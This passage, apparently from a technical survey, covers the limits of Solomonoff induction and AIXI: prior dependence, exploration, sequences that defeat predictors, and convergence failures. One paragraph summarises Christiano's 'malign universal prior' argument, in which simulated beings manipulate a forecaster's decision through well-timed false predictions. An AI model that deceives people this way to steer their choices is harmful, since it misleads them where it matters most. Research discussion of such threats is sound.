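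The dogmatic machine is close to an ordinary one by the standard of the invariance theorem. Leike and Hutter calculate that it can run the ordinary machine with a compiler of −log₂ ε bits, rounded up, which is 7 bits for ε = 0.01. A compiler of that length adds at most 7 bits to a predictor's total loss on an infinite sequence, but the agent with the levers loses 0.98 at every step.

Leike and Hutter also apply these priors to Shane Legg and Hutter's proposed measure of intelligence, which averages a policy's rewards over all environments under a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if it uses the same prior as the measure. If the priors differ, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum, and under a suitable prior, a policy that does nothing scores arbitrarily close to the maximum.

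*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) adds a third construction, the *Gödel prior*, which targets AIXItl, a computable approximation to AIXI that runs a program only after proving that the program does not overstate the rewards it will earn. The machine first searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic, for a number of steps that grows with time. If it finds one, it reports an impossibly high value. Assuming the axioms are consistent, the search never succeeds, so this machine produces the same outputs as an ordinary one, and the compiler has length zero. But a proof that a program does not overstate its rewards would also prove the axioms consistent, and Gödel showed that consistent axioms of this kind cannot prove their own consistency. AIXItl therefore approves no programs, purely because of how the machine was written down.

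### Adding exploration

A better prior would not fully solve AIXI's problem. Leike presents a theorem by Laurent Orseau that applies to every prior over all computable environments. For each such prior, there is an environment in which the agent eventually falls short of the best achievable value by 1/2 and never recovers. The agent tries an alternative several times, gets little reward, and eventually decides that further tests are not worthwhile, so it does not find out if the alternative later begins to give high reward.

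The remedy is to make the agent explore more than is optimal under its prior. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp adds periods of exploration to AIXI. Its average shortfall from the best achievable value goes to zero in every environment in the class, whatever the reference machine, provided its planning horizon grows more slowly than the time elapsed. Another method, Thompson sampling, picks an environment at random according to the current weights, acts for a while as if it were the true one, then picks again. Leike proves that its expected shortfall goes to zero under any of the usual ways of discounting later rewards.

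Both guarantees are weaker than they sound because they compare the agent only with the best policy available from its current position, so an agent stuck in an inescapable trap with no rewards counts as optimal. Leike and Hutter point out that BayesExp must explore even when it expects the exploratory actions to be extremely dangerous or to lose a great deal of reward. Thompson sampling can also be wasteful. If one lever is known to give a reward of almost 1 and exactly one of n others gives 1, the agent will try about n/2 levers on average to gain the small difference. Exploration removes the dependence on the prior in the long run, but the agent loses reward early on.

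### Looking for a natural machine

Müller tried to remove the dependence on the choice of machine by assigning each universal machine a probability. One could then average the priors of all machines to obtain a single prior not tied to any one machine. The idea is that unnatural machines should be hard to simulate. The machine with the million-bit string built in can simulate an ordinary machine after reading one bit, but the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to simulate it.

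Müller turns this into a random walk among universal machines. The walk starts at any universal machine, which reads a random bit. The machine then processes the rest of its input as some machine would, perhaps a different one, and the walk moves to that machine. If only one of the two bits leads to a universal machine, the walk uses that bit. If the walk had a stationary distribution, the long-run share of time it spent at each machine would not depend on the starting point, and these shares would be the desired probabilities.

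There is no such distribution. Müller proves this with a chain of machines M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on. Machine Mᵢ reads i bits. If all of them are zeros, it turns into an ordinary universal machine, and otherwise it turns into Mᵢ₊₁. The chance of leaving the chain is 1/2 at the first machine, 1/4 at the second and 1/8 at the third. The chance of never leaving is the infinite product

(1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/8)… ≈ 0.289.

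A walk starting at M₁ therefore has at least a 29% chance of moving along the chain forever. Müller compares the chain to a computer virus because each machine mostly simulates slightly altered copies of itself.

Smaller sets of machines can have a stationary distribution. For example, one can pick a reset word and alter every machine so that reading this word anywhere in the input makes it restart as a fixed machine U. The walk then keeps returning to U. But the probabilities depend on the reset word and on U, which are still arbitrary choices.

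A second argument explains the failure more generally. Suppose a computable rule relabels strings one-to-one, such as by swapping every 0 with a 1, and is applied to the outputs of all machines. The relabeled machines simulate each other exactly as the originals did. If a set of machines includes all its own relabelings, a string must have the same probability as every string it can be relabeled as. For the set of all universal machines, infinitely many strings would then have equal probability, which is impossible unless that probability is zero. If a set does not include all its relabelings, a relabeled set is an equally good candidate and gives different probabilities.

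In practice, relabeling is a change of encoding. Two physicists describing the same box of gas may record positions and velocities in different orders or formats, and a computable rule translates one record into the other. Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the constants must fail because none can determine which encoding is right. The argument rules out any method that treats all encodings alike, but it is not a theorem about all possible methods. It leaves open only methods that begin by preferring some encodings.

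Leike and Hutter consider accepting only machines that have short compilers to and from a trusted reference machine. This would exclude the machine with the million random bits, but we would still have to choose which machine to trust. It also may not exclude the dogmatic machine. Its compiler on the ordinary machine has to describe π and ε, and both descriptions are short if π is a simple policy such as "do nothing".

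### Using background knowledge

A forecaster usually knows something about the problem, and that knowledge can partly serve the purpose intended for a natural machine. One way to use it is through the weights. If ρ is a computable prior that an expert considers suitable, then ½ρ + ½M is a universal prior that loses at most one bit to either ρ or M on any sequence. The same construction underlies the dogmatic prior, but here it is useful.

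The other way is to put the background knowledge, written as a string y, in front of the data and to let Bayes' rule adjust the weights. Rathmanner and Hutter give a limit that shows what earlier data are worth. After n bits of data y from a computable source μ, the expected sum of all future errors is at most

(K(μ | y) + K(n)) ln 2 + a constant.

Here K(μ | y) is the length of the shortest program that computes μ given y as input, and each error is a Hellinger distance, another measure of the gap between two sets of probabilities. The paper's example is a source that repeats one image, which takes about a million bits to describe. Before any data arrives, the limit on the total error is proportional to that million. After the image has appeared once, a short program can copy it from y, so the limit on the remaining error is very small.

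Background knowledge also shortens compilers. If y includes a full description of machine V, then U can simulate V with a short program that refers to y. A large and varied y should therefore reduce the disagreement between ordinary machines. It can't do so for machines designed after seeing y, since such a machine can have a one-bit program that prints y and then any chosen continuation. For an agent, the content of y matters more than its length. A long record of following π leaves the dogmatic prior unchanged, but a single record of departing from π and then receiving a reward refutes ν.

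### The claim that the universal prior is malign

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has argued that the universal prior is "malign" even on an ordinary reference machine. Some short programs simulate whole universes, and intelligent beings might evolve in a few of them. These beings could work out that someone elsewhere relies on the universal prior, produce output that matches that person's data up to an important decision, and alter what comes right after it. If the person gave this hypothesis a high weight, they would expect the consequences the beings had chosen and might decide as the beings wished. The hypothesis would have a high weight if it took fewer bits to describe the beings' universe and the place where they write their output than to describe the true source of the data. Critics doubt that all these conditions can hold together, and each false prediction would reduce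 the hypothesis's weight. The limit on total error still applies, but it does not prevent a few errors at carefully chosen moments. A defeating sequence requires no such beings and no special hypothesis, because someone constructs it from the predictor's own probabilities.

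## Building a sequence that defeats a computable predictor

Building the sequence requires only a copy of the predictor. Running it on the empty string gives its probability that the first bit is a 1. If this probability is above 1/2, the first bit of the sequence is 0. Otherwise, it is 1. Each later bit is chosen in the same way, by running the predictor on the bits so far. Continuing forever gives a sequence that defeats the predictor.

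The sequence is computable, because these steps make up a program. A computable predictor returns a probability for every finite string, so each new bit takes finite time to compute. The predictor's probabilities depend only on the bits so far, so anyone with a copy of it can work out the first million bits of the sequence in advance, with no need for an opponent who reacts to each prediction.

In Sterkenburg's definition, a predictor converges on a sequence if the probability it assigns to the actual next bit approaches 1. On the defeating sequence this probability is never more than 1/2, so the predictor never converges. If it must name a single bit, choosing 1 when its probability for 1 is above 1/2 and 0 otherwise, it is wrong at every step. Therefore no computable predictor learns every computable sequence. The proof uses only the predictor's outputs, so it covers any computable learner,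 whether or not it works with hypotheses, as *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models* (Legg, Poland and Zeugmann, 2008) emphasizes.

A program may be able to calculate a probability only to a chosen accuracy, so if the true value is exactly 1/2, increasing the accuracy may never show how it compares with 1/2. The program can instead estimate the probability to within 0.01 and compare the estimate with 1/2. The predictor then gives the written bit a probability of at most 0.51, which still does not approach 1.

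Other predictors may predict the same sequence well. The program that generates the sequence can also predict it perfectly, and that program is only slightly longer than the defeated predictor's program.

### Laplace's rule

After n bits, k of them ones, Laplace's rule gives a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) that the next bit is a 1. After eight ones in ten bits, for example, the probability is 9/12, or 75%. *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (Belot, 2020) describes the rule as a mixture over all possible biases of a coin, with every bias weighted equally. If the bits come from a biased coin, the rule's probabilities converge to the true bias.

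The table shows the first six steps of the construction, with a tie counting as a guess of 0.

| Bits so far | Probability that the next bit is 1 | Guess | Bit written |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 2/4 | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | 3/5 | 1 | 0 |
| 1010 | 3/6 | 0 | 1 |
| 10101 | 4/7 | 1 | 0 |

After an even number of bits, half are ones, so the probability of a 1 is exactly 1/2. The rule predicts 0, and the next bit is 1. There is now one more 1 than there are zeros, so the probability of a 1 is above 1/2. The rule predicts 1, and the next bit is 0, which restores the balance. This pattern continues forever, so the defeating sequence is 101010... and the rule is wrong at every step.

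The rule's probabilities converge to 1/2, which is the correct fraction of ones in this sequence. But the rule uses only the counts of ones and zeros, so it can't detect that they alternate.

Mixing Laplace's rule with the hypothesis "101010...", each with a weight of 1/2, gives a predictor that learns the alternating sequence but is defeated by another. Its first probability for a 1 is ½ · ½ + ½ · 1 = 3/4, so the new defeating sequence begins with a 0. That bit rules out the alternating hypothesis and leaves only Laplace's rule, which now assigns a probability of 1/3 to a 1, so the next bit is a 1. The counts of 0s and 1s are then equal, and the old pattern starts again. The result is 01101010..., which is the old defeating sequence with 01 in front.

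Belot proves a general version of this result for predictors that output single bits. Given any computable predictor and any list of sequences that a program can generate, another computable predictor learns every sequence on the list and every sequence the first one learned. Because the new predictor is also computable, some sequence defeats it too, so it can be improved in the same way and no computable predictor is best.

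### Putnam's argument against Carnap

In 1963, a year before Solomonoff's paper, the philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument of this kind against Carnap's attempt to define a logical measure of evidence. Putnam reasoned that if there were one correct definition, a computer that followed it would be the "cleverest possible" learning machine. He set two conditions that such a definition should meet and proved that no definition can meet both. *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (Sterkenburg, 2018) examines the dispute.

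The first condition is that the predictor must detect every computable pattern. If the data follow such a pattern, the predictor's probability that the next bit will fit it must eventually rise above 1/2 and stay there.

The second condition is that people must be able to compute with it. Putnam required that, given a computable pattern and the number of bits seen so far, it be possible to compute how many more bits must fit the pattern before the probability that the next bit fits rises above 1/2. Later accounts usually make the stronger demand that the probabilities themselves be computable.

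Even this weaker condition lets us construct a sequence that violates the first. "Ones from now on" is a computable pattern, so we can compute how many ones it takes before the probability of another 1 exceeds 1/2. We write that many ones, then a 0, and repeat this indefinitely, recalculating the number of ones for each new string. The sequence is computable, but the predictor gives each 0 a probability below 1/2, so the probability of the correct next bit never stays above 1/2. The predictor may do better on this sequence than on the one at the start of the section, because it can be right about most of the ones.

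One of Carnap's two replies was that his published systems assumed no order among the observed individuals, so an argument about sequences did not apply to them. Sterkenburg points out that Carnap accepted elsewhere that inductive logic would have to deal with order, and planned to extend it to do so. Solomonoff's theory is about sequences from the outset, so this defense doesn't apply to it.

Carnap also replied that some computable patterns are not worth detecting. Putnam's example was a sequence in which the individuals at prime-numbered positions are red. Carnap thought no physicist would take such a law seriously, and wanted to consider only "laws of finite span", in which the probability of each bit depends on a fixed number of bits just before it. Putnam answered that existing scientific methods could establish the prime-number law, so an adequate reconstruction of those methods should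 also be able to establish it.

Laplace's rule still fails under Carnap's restriction, because 101010... is a law of finite span, with each bit the opposite of the one before. But the restriction does make Putnam's conditions compatible, at least for deterministic laws. If the previous k bits determine the next one, the sequence must eventually repeat, since there are only 2ᵏ blocks of k bits. A program can list all sequences that end in a repeating cycle, so by Belot's theorem some computable predictor learns all of them. The sequence that defeats this predictor never settles into a cycle, and Carnap could dismiss it as a law that nobody would consider. Putnam's theorem does not settle whether that dismissal is reasonable.

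Putnam believed that science escapes the problem. Scientists propose hypotheses over time, and they can always accept the earliest proposal that is consistent with all the data so far. If someone proposes the true computable hypothesis, this method eventually accepts it and keeps it. Sterkenburg objects that Bayesian methods have the same conditional guarantee, since a mixture learns any hypothesis it includes. If a program supplies the proposals, the method is a computable predictor, so some sequence defeats it. If people supply them, the method depends on something outside any formal rule, but a Bayesian could use the same proposals.

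### Calibration

Statisticians reached a similar result while studying weather forecasts. A forecaster is calibrated if the stated probabilities match long-run frequencies, so that it rains on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid proved that any forecaster who derives all forecasts from a single prior must be certain of being calibrated. The prior gives probability 1 to the set of sequences on which it is calibrated, even if the actual sequence is not in that set.

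Dawid wondered whether some prior might deserve this confidence by being calibrated on every possible sequence, though he doubted it. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, settled the question in a single page. Suppose nature looks at the forecast x and makes it rain with probability

f(x) = x + ½ if x is at most ½, and f(x) = 1 − x if x is above ½.

It rains with probability 80% when the forecast is 30%, and with probability 20% when the forecast is 80%. The probability of rain, f(x), never equals the forecast, x, so on the days with any given forecast, the frequency of rain approaches a number different from the forecast.

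This argument needs a forecast that recurs infinitely often, so a forecaster who never states the same probability twice would pass the test trivially. A cruder test avoids this problem by sorting days into two groups, those with forecasts of at least 1/2 and those with forecasts below 1/2, and requiring the average forecast in each group to approach the frequency of the event. Belot, in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, credits Oakes and Dawid with showing in 1985 that no forecasting system passes even this test on every sequence. Suppose it snows exactly when the forecast is below 1/2. Then it never snows on days in the high group and always snows on days in the low group. At least one group contains infinitely many days, and in that group the average forecast differs from the frequency of snow by at least 1/2.

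This is the defeating sequence again, except that a tie now produces a 0. For Laplace's rule, it is 010101... instead of 101010.... The example also shows why days with high forecasts have to be separated from days with low ones. Over all days together, the rule's average forecast and the frequency of ones both approach 1/2, so the rule looks perfectly calibrated.

### How many sequences defeat a predictor

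Every predictor fails on some sequences, and Mark Schervish argued in 1985 that these failures are not rare. According to Belot, Schervish showed that every forecasting system is miscalibrated on uncountably many sequences, and that uncountably many sequences defeat all computable forecasting systems at once. The sequences in the second result cannot be computable, because a program that prints a sequence can also forecast it perfectly.

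Dawid replied that every computable prior gives this second set of sequences probability zero, so the sequences must in some sense be sparse. Belot responded by measuring the size of the set without using any prior.

The method uses a game in which two players build an infinite sequence by taking turns to add a finite string of any length. A set of sequences is *meagre* if the second player has a strategy that always keeps the final sequence out of the set, and a property is *typical* if the sequences without it form a meagre set. On every turn, the second player can add bits that contradict the forecaster until the average error in one of the two groups is at least 1/4, so the errors never converge to zero. The sequences on which a given forecaster is calibrated therefore form a meagre set, which means that failure of calibration is typical.

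Belot's 2020 paper extends the comparison to predictors that guess one bit at a time. Such a predictor learns a sequence if it makes only finitely many errors on it. After the last error, every bit matches the predictor's guess, so the string up to that point determines the rest of the sequence. There are only countably many finite strings, so every predictor learns only countably many sequences and fails on uncountably many. Laplace's rule, for example, learns exactly the sequences that are eventually all zeros or all ones.

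A more lenient standard allows infinitely many errors, provided that the fraction of guesses that are wrong tends to zero. Under this standard, a predictor that always guesses 1 succeeds on every sequence that has arbitrary bits at positions 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and ones everywhere else. There are uncountably many such sequences, so the sets of successes and failures no longer differ in cardinality. The set of successes is still meagre, because on each turn the second player can double the string's length with wrongly predicted bits, which brings the error rate back to at least one half.

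The same strategy works when the data must be computable, because the second player's strategy is computable if the predictor is. There are only countably many computable sequences, so the predictor's successes and failures are equally numerous, but Belot uses a computable version of the game to show that the successes are still meagre in a corresponding sense.

These results do not show how likely a forecaster is to fail. In the same game, the second player could alternate between very long runs of ones and zeros, each longer than the last, so that the frequency of ones never settles. A typical sequence in this sense has no long-run frequency, whereas a fair coin produces a frequency of 1/2 with probability 1. Dawid's measure of size has the opposite weakness, because it relies on priors to judge how often priors fail, and neither measure identifies which sequences occur in the world.

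Belot also discusses a set of sequences that shows why the construction needs a predictor that always outputs a prediction. Given a numbering of all programs, a sequence is self-describing if, for some k, it begins with k ones and a 0 and program number k prints it. A method can predict such a sequence by reading off k, running program k and copying its output. This works on every self-describing sequence, but on other data program k may run forever without printing the next bit. The method then returns no prediction, so it does not count as a computable predictor.

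No computable predictor learns all the self-describing sequences. For any such predictor, Kleene's recursion theorem lets us write a program that uses its own number k. The program prints k ones and a 0, and then at every step prints the bit to which the predictor assigns the lower probability. Its output is self-describing, and the predictor is wrong about every bit after the first 0.

### Predictors that toss coins

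The construction relies on knowing what the predictor will do, but Legg shows in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) how to adapt it to a predictor that guesses randomly. At each step, the program that builds the sequence simulates the predictor to estimate how likely each guess is, then writes the less likely bit. The sequence depends on these probabilities and not on the predictor's random choices, so it is still a single computable sequence, fixed in advance.

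A predictor that makes definite guesses is wrong every time, but one that uses randomness does better because it sometimes guesses the right bit by luck. Its chance of guessing right is never significantly above 1/2, so in the long run it does no better than tossing a fair coin.

Suppose, for example, that we randomize Laplace's rule so that it guesses 1 with the probability it assigns to 1. On 101010..., its chances of being right in the first six steps are 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2 and 3/7. Over the first 100 steps, it makes about 49 correct guesses on average, while the original rule makes none. A predictor that detected the alternation would get almost all of them right.

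Randomizing helps much more with calibration. In *Asymptotic Calibration*, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra treat forecasting as a game in which nature picks the whole data sequence at the start and the forecaster picks an algorithm. Nature wins if the forecaster cannot randomize, but a forecaster who chooses each day's forecast partly at random can win, because nature does not know whether it will fall just above or just below a given value. Belot notes that this advantage disappears if nature sees each day's forecast before choosing that day's outcome.

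This does not contradict Legg's result, because calibration is a much weaker requirement than prediction. A forecaster who announces 50% every day is perfectly calibrated on 101010..., but gives no indication of which bit comes next.

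## Building a sequence that defeats Solomonoff's prior

No program can print a sequence that defeats M, because M learns every computable sequence. The construction in the previous section needs a computable predictor, and M is not computable.

A defeating sequence still exists, because M(x) is a definite number for every string x, so the construction picks a definite bit at every step. The remaining question is what calculating those bits requires.

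### Estimating M's predictions

M's predictions are limit-computable, because each is a ratio, M(x1)/M(x), of two numbers that a program can approach from below. The estimated ratio can rise or fall before it settles. Suppose the current estimates are 0.006 for M(x1) and 0.010 for M(x), so the prediction is 60%. If the search then finds programs that print x0 and contribute 0.005, the estimate for M(x) rises to 0.015 and the prediction falls to 40%.

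No method can avoid these reversals by approaching the predictions from below, as Leike and Hutter proved in 2015. Sterkenburg later found a simpler proof, based on Putnam's argument against Carnap. Suppose some program produced estimates that never decrease and approach the true probability. Once an estimate passes 1/2, the true probability must also be above 1/2, so the program can confirm this in finite time. It can never confirm that a probability is at most 1/2, because the estimate might still rise. The construction can therefore rely only on confirmations that a probability is above 1/2.

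As in Putnam's argument, we write enough ones to bring the probability of another 1 above 1/2, then a 0, and repeat this forever. To find how many ones are enough, a program tests longer and longer blocks in parallel until one of the estimates passes 1/2. The search must succeed, because a sequence that continues with ones forever is computable, so M's probability of another 1 approaches 1 along it. The resulting sequence is computable, and M gives each of the zeros that end the blocks a probability below 1/2. But M's predictions converge to the correct ones on every computable sequence, so estimates that never decrease cannot exist.

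Leike and Hutter's own proof uses sequences in which every bit appears twice, such as 00110011. It relies on an earlier theorem that for some sequence of this kind, M's probability for the second bit of each pair does not converge to 1. Consider a semimeasure ν that uses M's prediction for the first bit of each pair and assigns probability 1 to the second bit matching the first. If M's predictions were lower semicomputable, ν would be too, and M would have to dominate it. But on this sequence, the ratio of M to ν is the product of M's probabilities for the second bits. Infinitely many of these lie below some fixed number less than 1, so the product goes to zero and M does not dominate ν. M's predictions are therefore not lower semicomputable. The earlier theorem also shows that M can fail to learn a trivial rule about half of the bits when the other half are uncomputable.

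One could still run the block construction on the real estimates, writing a 0 as soon as an estimate for another 1 exceeds 1/2. This produces a computable sequence, so M eventually gives each of its zeros a probability close to 1. All but finitely many of the estimates that triggered a 0 must therefore have been far too high.

Anyone who wants to use M faces the same difficulty. Sterkenburg points out that a forecaster must eventually stop improving the estimates and announce a prediction. If a program decides when to stop, the forecaster is using a computable predictor, which some computable sequence defeats. If no program can make that decision, it is hard to see how the estimates make M usable in practice.

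### Choosing the bits with a halting oracle

With a halting oracle, we can determine how accurate these estimates are. We write a program that raises its estimate of M(x) step by step and stops if the estimate exceeds 1/2. We then ask the oracle whether the program stops. If it does, we repeat the question with 3/4, and if it doesn't, with 1/4. Each answer halves the interval in which M(x) can lie, so ten questions locate it to within about a thousandth. Doing the same for M(x0) and M(x1) lets us compute M's predictions to any accuracy.

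Exact ties remain a problem. If the probability of a 1 is exactly 1/2, no number of halvings will show that it is not slightly above or below. Hutter and Muchnik (2007), in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*, avoid the same problem for computable predictors with a tolerance that shrinks over time, and their method also works here. At step n, we accept the first bit whose probability we can show to be below

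½ · (1 + 1/n²).

At least one bit always qualifies, because the two probabilities add up to at most 1 and so cannot both exceed 1/2. The limit is 0.505 at step 10 and 0.50005 at step 100. The product of the factors (1 + 1/n²) over all steps is about 3.68, so the tolerance raises the bound on M's probability for the first n bits from 2⁻ⁿ to less than 4 · 2⁻ⁿ, for every n.

Hutter and Muchnik also use a rule that needs no tolerance. If s is the string so far, bit number n is 0 if M(s0) is at most 2⁻ⁿ, and 1 otherwise. The rule compares M with a known fraction, so a single question to the oracle settles each bit. M gives the first n bits of the resulting sequence, α, a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ. To see why, suppose this bound holds for s, so M(s) is at most 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾. If bit n is 1, then M(s0) is more than 2⁻ⁿ, which leaves less than 2⁻ⁿ for s1. M may give some bits of α a probability above 1/2,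 but lower probabilities on other bits make up for it.

Both methods produce a definite sequence, and anyone with the oracle could calculate its first million bits. Without the oracle, an ordinary program can only produce provisional bits. It assumes that every program we would ask the oracle about runs forever, and revises the bits whenever one stops. Each bit depends on finitely many questions, so it eventually settles, but we cannot know when. The sequence is therefore limit-computable, like M's predictions.

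The sequence built with the shrinking tolerance is fully determined, but M's predictions for it approach those of a fair coin, so M does not make confident errors forever. The fair coin is one of the hypotheses in M, so M's probability for the first n bits is at least some fixed fraction of 2⁻ⁿ, and it is also less than 4 · 2⁻ⁿ. These bounds allow only a finite total shortfall below 1/2, so M's probability for the bit that occurs must approach 1/2.

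### Stronger oracles

A predictor with access to the halting oracle can compute this sequence and predict it perfectly. But the oracle decides halting only for ordinary programs. Programs that consult the oracle have their own halting problem, which none of them can solve, by the same argument as for ordinary programs. Solving it takes a second-level oracle, and the halting problem for programs that consult that oracle takes a third-level one.

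The construction repeats at each oracle level. A stronger universal prior, built from programs that can consult the halting oracle, learns every sequence that such programs can print, including the one that defeats M. Calculating this prior's predictions takes a second-level oracle. With that oracle, we can again choose the less likely bit at each step, within a shrinking tolerance, to obtain a sequence that defeats the stronger prior.

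| Predictor | What calculates both the predictor and its defeating sequence | Prior that learns the defeating sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Any computable predictor | An ordinary program | M |
| M | A program with a halting oracle | The prior over programs with a halting oracle |
| The prior over programs with a halting oracle | A program with a second-level oracle | The prior over programs with a second-level oracle |

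Sterkenburg uses this pattern to reject the defense that M, though it cannot predict every sequence, does as well as any other possible method. M's probabilities for whole strings satisfy a version of this claim, because M dominates every lower semicomputable semimeasure. But a forecaster uses next-bit predictions, and M's are only limit-computable. If limit-computable predictors count as possible methods, they include one that always predicts M's defeating sequence correctly, and M does not match it.

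Restricting the methods to lower semicomputable predictions does not help either. For any such predictor, the block construction yields a computable sequence on which the predictor never converges. If the search for a long enough block of ones never ends, the predictor fails on a sequence that continues with ones forever. Both arguments also hold for stronger oracles, so Sterkenburg concludes that no level contains a predictor that is optimal among all predictors of that level.

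Some alternatives to M are harder to compute than M itself. Leike and Hutter study a version of M that leaves out every program whose output eventually stops. This version loses no probability between one bit and the next, but for some reference machines it is not even limit-computable. A halting oracle can confirm that a program will print any given number of further bits, but it can't determine in one query whether the program will keep printing forever. Hutter and Muchnik conjecture that the mixture over all computable measures is not limit-computable either.

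### The digits of a halting probability

M can also fail on a sequence that wasn't built from its predictions. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (Aaronson, 2013) gives the example of Chaitin's constant Ω, the probability that a randomly generated program halts. The binary digits of Ω form a fixed sequence that a machine with a halting oracle can compute, but M predicts them hardly better than random guessing.

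The proof relies on the fact that no program much shorter than n bits prints the first n digits of Ω. Suppose M gave those digits a probability of L/2ⁿ, L times the probability under a fair coin. The probabilities of all n-bit strings add up to at most 1, so at most 2ⁿ/L strings can have a probability that high. A program can list these strings as its estimates of M rise, so we could describe the digits of Ω by their position on the list. That takes about n − log₂ L bits, plus about log₂ n bits to specify n. If L were much greater than n, the description would be too short. M's probability for the first 1,000 digits is therefore at most roughly 1,000 times the coin's, an advantage of at most about 10 bits of log loss.

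### Random sequences on which M does not converge

The digits of Ω do not come from a computable source, so the convergence theorem does not apply to them. More surprisingly, M can also fail on data that look like the output of a computable source. Solomonoff's theorem guarantees that M's predictions converge to those of the source with probability 1, but this allows exceptions that together have probability zero. Every individual infinite sequence of fair coin flips has probability zero, so the theorem does not establish whether M converges on any particular one.

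Researchers hoped that the exceptions would all be visibly unusual, such as a coin that lands heads every time. The standard way to exclude unusual sequences is Martin-Löf randomness. A sequence is random in this sense, relative to a measure μ, if it passes every statistical test that a program can carry out in a suitable sense, including the requirement that frequencies approach their expected values. Levin gave an equivalent definition in terms of M, that there is a constant c for which

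M(x) ≤ c · μ(x) for every beginning x of the sequence.

M's total log loss on the sequence is never more than log₂ c bits below μ's, because the sequence has no further pattern to exploit. The set of random sequences has probability 1 under μ. The sequence that defeats M is random relative to a fair coin, since M assigns its first n bits a probability below 4 · 2⁻ⁿ.

Hutter and Muchnik showed that at least one universal prior does not converge on every random sequence. Such convergence had seemed natural for M, especially as randomness can be defined using M itself. Hutter and Muchnik report that a textbook by Ming Li and Paul Vitányi, and a later article by the same pair, contained an erroneous proof that M converges on every random sequence.

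The counterexample uses the sequence α from the one-question rule, which is random relative to a fair coin. The terms of α are the binary digits of a number a between 0 and 1. As a program's estimates of M rise, its estimate of a can only rise too. The program can therefore approach from below a semimeasure ν that behaves like the distribution of the binary digits of a number drawn uniformly between 0 and a.

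Suppose a is 0.3, which begins 0.01 in binary. Any number whose first binary digit is 1 is at least 0.5, so ν assigns probability 1 to a first digit of 0. The second digit is 1 only for numbers between 0.25 and 0.3, so ν assigns that digit a probability of 0.05/0.3, or 1/6. Wherever α has a 0, ν assigns it probability 1, because a 1 there would make the number larger than a. The low probabilities ν assigns to the ones in α offset this gain on the zeros.

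Hutter and Muchnik mix ν with any universal prior, giving ν a weight of 8/9 and the other prior 1/9. The mixture is also a universal prior. They calculate that whenever α has a 0 followed by a 1, the mixture gives the 0 a probability of at least 2/3. This pattern recurs at a fixed positive fraction of the positions, so the predictions never converge to the coin's probability of 1/2.

The large weight on ν makes this prior look contrived, like the rigged reference machines. A second proof by Hutter and Muchnik shows that mixing in an arbitrarily small amount of another semimeasure can destroy convergence. It establishes only that either the original prior or the altered one fails, without identifying which. It left open whether some better-designed universal prior converges on every random sequence.

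### The extension to every universal mixture

Lattimore and Hutter showed that for every universal mixture M, there is a sequence, random relative to a fair coin, on which M's probabilities for 0 and 1 do not both converge to 1/2. Saarinen's master's thesis, *Limits of Solomonoff Induction* (2025), presents their theorem and extends it beyond the fair coin.

The proof uses the sequence α built for the given M. It also uses a semimeasure ν that assigns probability zero to any string with a 1 where the rule for α requires a 0, and equals M on all other strings. A program can approximate ν from below, so ν is one of the hypotheses in M and has some weight w. Because ν and M assign the same probability to every prefix of α, Bayes' rule never changes the weight of ν along α.

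Now take a step at which α has a 0, and let p be M's probability for that 0. ν also gives the 0 probability p, but it gives a 1 no probability at all. The other hypotheses have a combined weight of 1 − w, and on average they also give the 0 probability p, so they can give a 1 at most 1 − p. M's probability for a 1 is therefore at most

(1 − w)(1 − p).

If p approaches 1/2, this approaches (1 − w)/2, which is less than 1/2. Since α has infinitely many zeros, the two probabilities can't both converge to 1/2.

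The theorem rules out exact convergence, but the error it guarantees may be too small for a forecaster ever to notice. If w is 0.01 and p is close to 1/2, M's probability for a 1 is at most about 0.495. The actual weight w depends on the reference machine and could be as small as 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

Saarinen replaces the fair coin with any computable measure that keeps the probability of each next bit between ε and 1 − ε, for some fixed ε above zero. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time qualifies with ε = 0.05. Some such restriction is necessary because, if the source is certain to produce one computable sequence, that sequence is the only random one relative to the source, and M converges on it.

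The table lists what each result assumes and proves. "Actual bit" means that M's probability for the bit that occurs fails to converge to the source's probability. "Both bits" means that M's probabilities for 0 and 1 do not both converge to the source's, which is a weaker failure.

| Result | Universal priors | Source | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hutter and Muchnik | At least one | Fair coin | Actual bit |
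| Lattimore and Hutter | Every universal mixture | Fair coin | Both bits |
| Saarinen, first theorem | At least one for each source | Any computable measure with next-bit probabilities between ε and 1 − ε | Actual bit |
| Saarinen, second theorem | Every universal mixture | The same | Both bits |

Saarinen words the first theorem as if a single prior failed for all of these sources, but the proof constructs the prior from the source, so it shows only that each source has some prior that fails. Saarinen also credits Lattimore and Hutter with a result about the actual bit. The theorems about mixtures do not automatically apply to priors that dominate every lower semicomputable semimeasure but are not mixtures.

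### Why convergence with probability 1 still holds

None of these results contradicts Solomonoff's theorem, because the sequences on which a given M fails to converge have a combined probability of zero. Some of these sequences are still Martin-Löf random. Martin-Löf's definition excludes many sets of probability zero, but it cannot exclude all of them, because each infinite sequence of coin flips forms such a set on its own.

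Hutter and Muchnik also show that large total errors are very unlikely. They measure total error by summing the Hellinger distances between M's predictions and the true source's over all steps. If the source has weight w in M, the probability that this sum reaches ln(1/w) + c is at most e^(−c/2), which is less than 1 in 20,000 for c = 20. Someone who tosses a real coin therefore has no reason to expect a sequence like α.

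Hutter and Muchnik give up some of M's generality to construct a lower semicomputable semimeasure W whose predictions converge on every random sequence of every computable measure. W is a mixture that includes a hypothesis at length n only if the probabilities it assigns to strings of that length add up to more than 1 − 1/n. A measure passes this test at every length, while a semimeasure that has lost 1% of its probability fails it from length 100 onwards. Hypotheses that lose probability therefore contribute nothing to W's predictions on long strings, which removes the kind of hypothesis that prevents M from converging on α.

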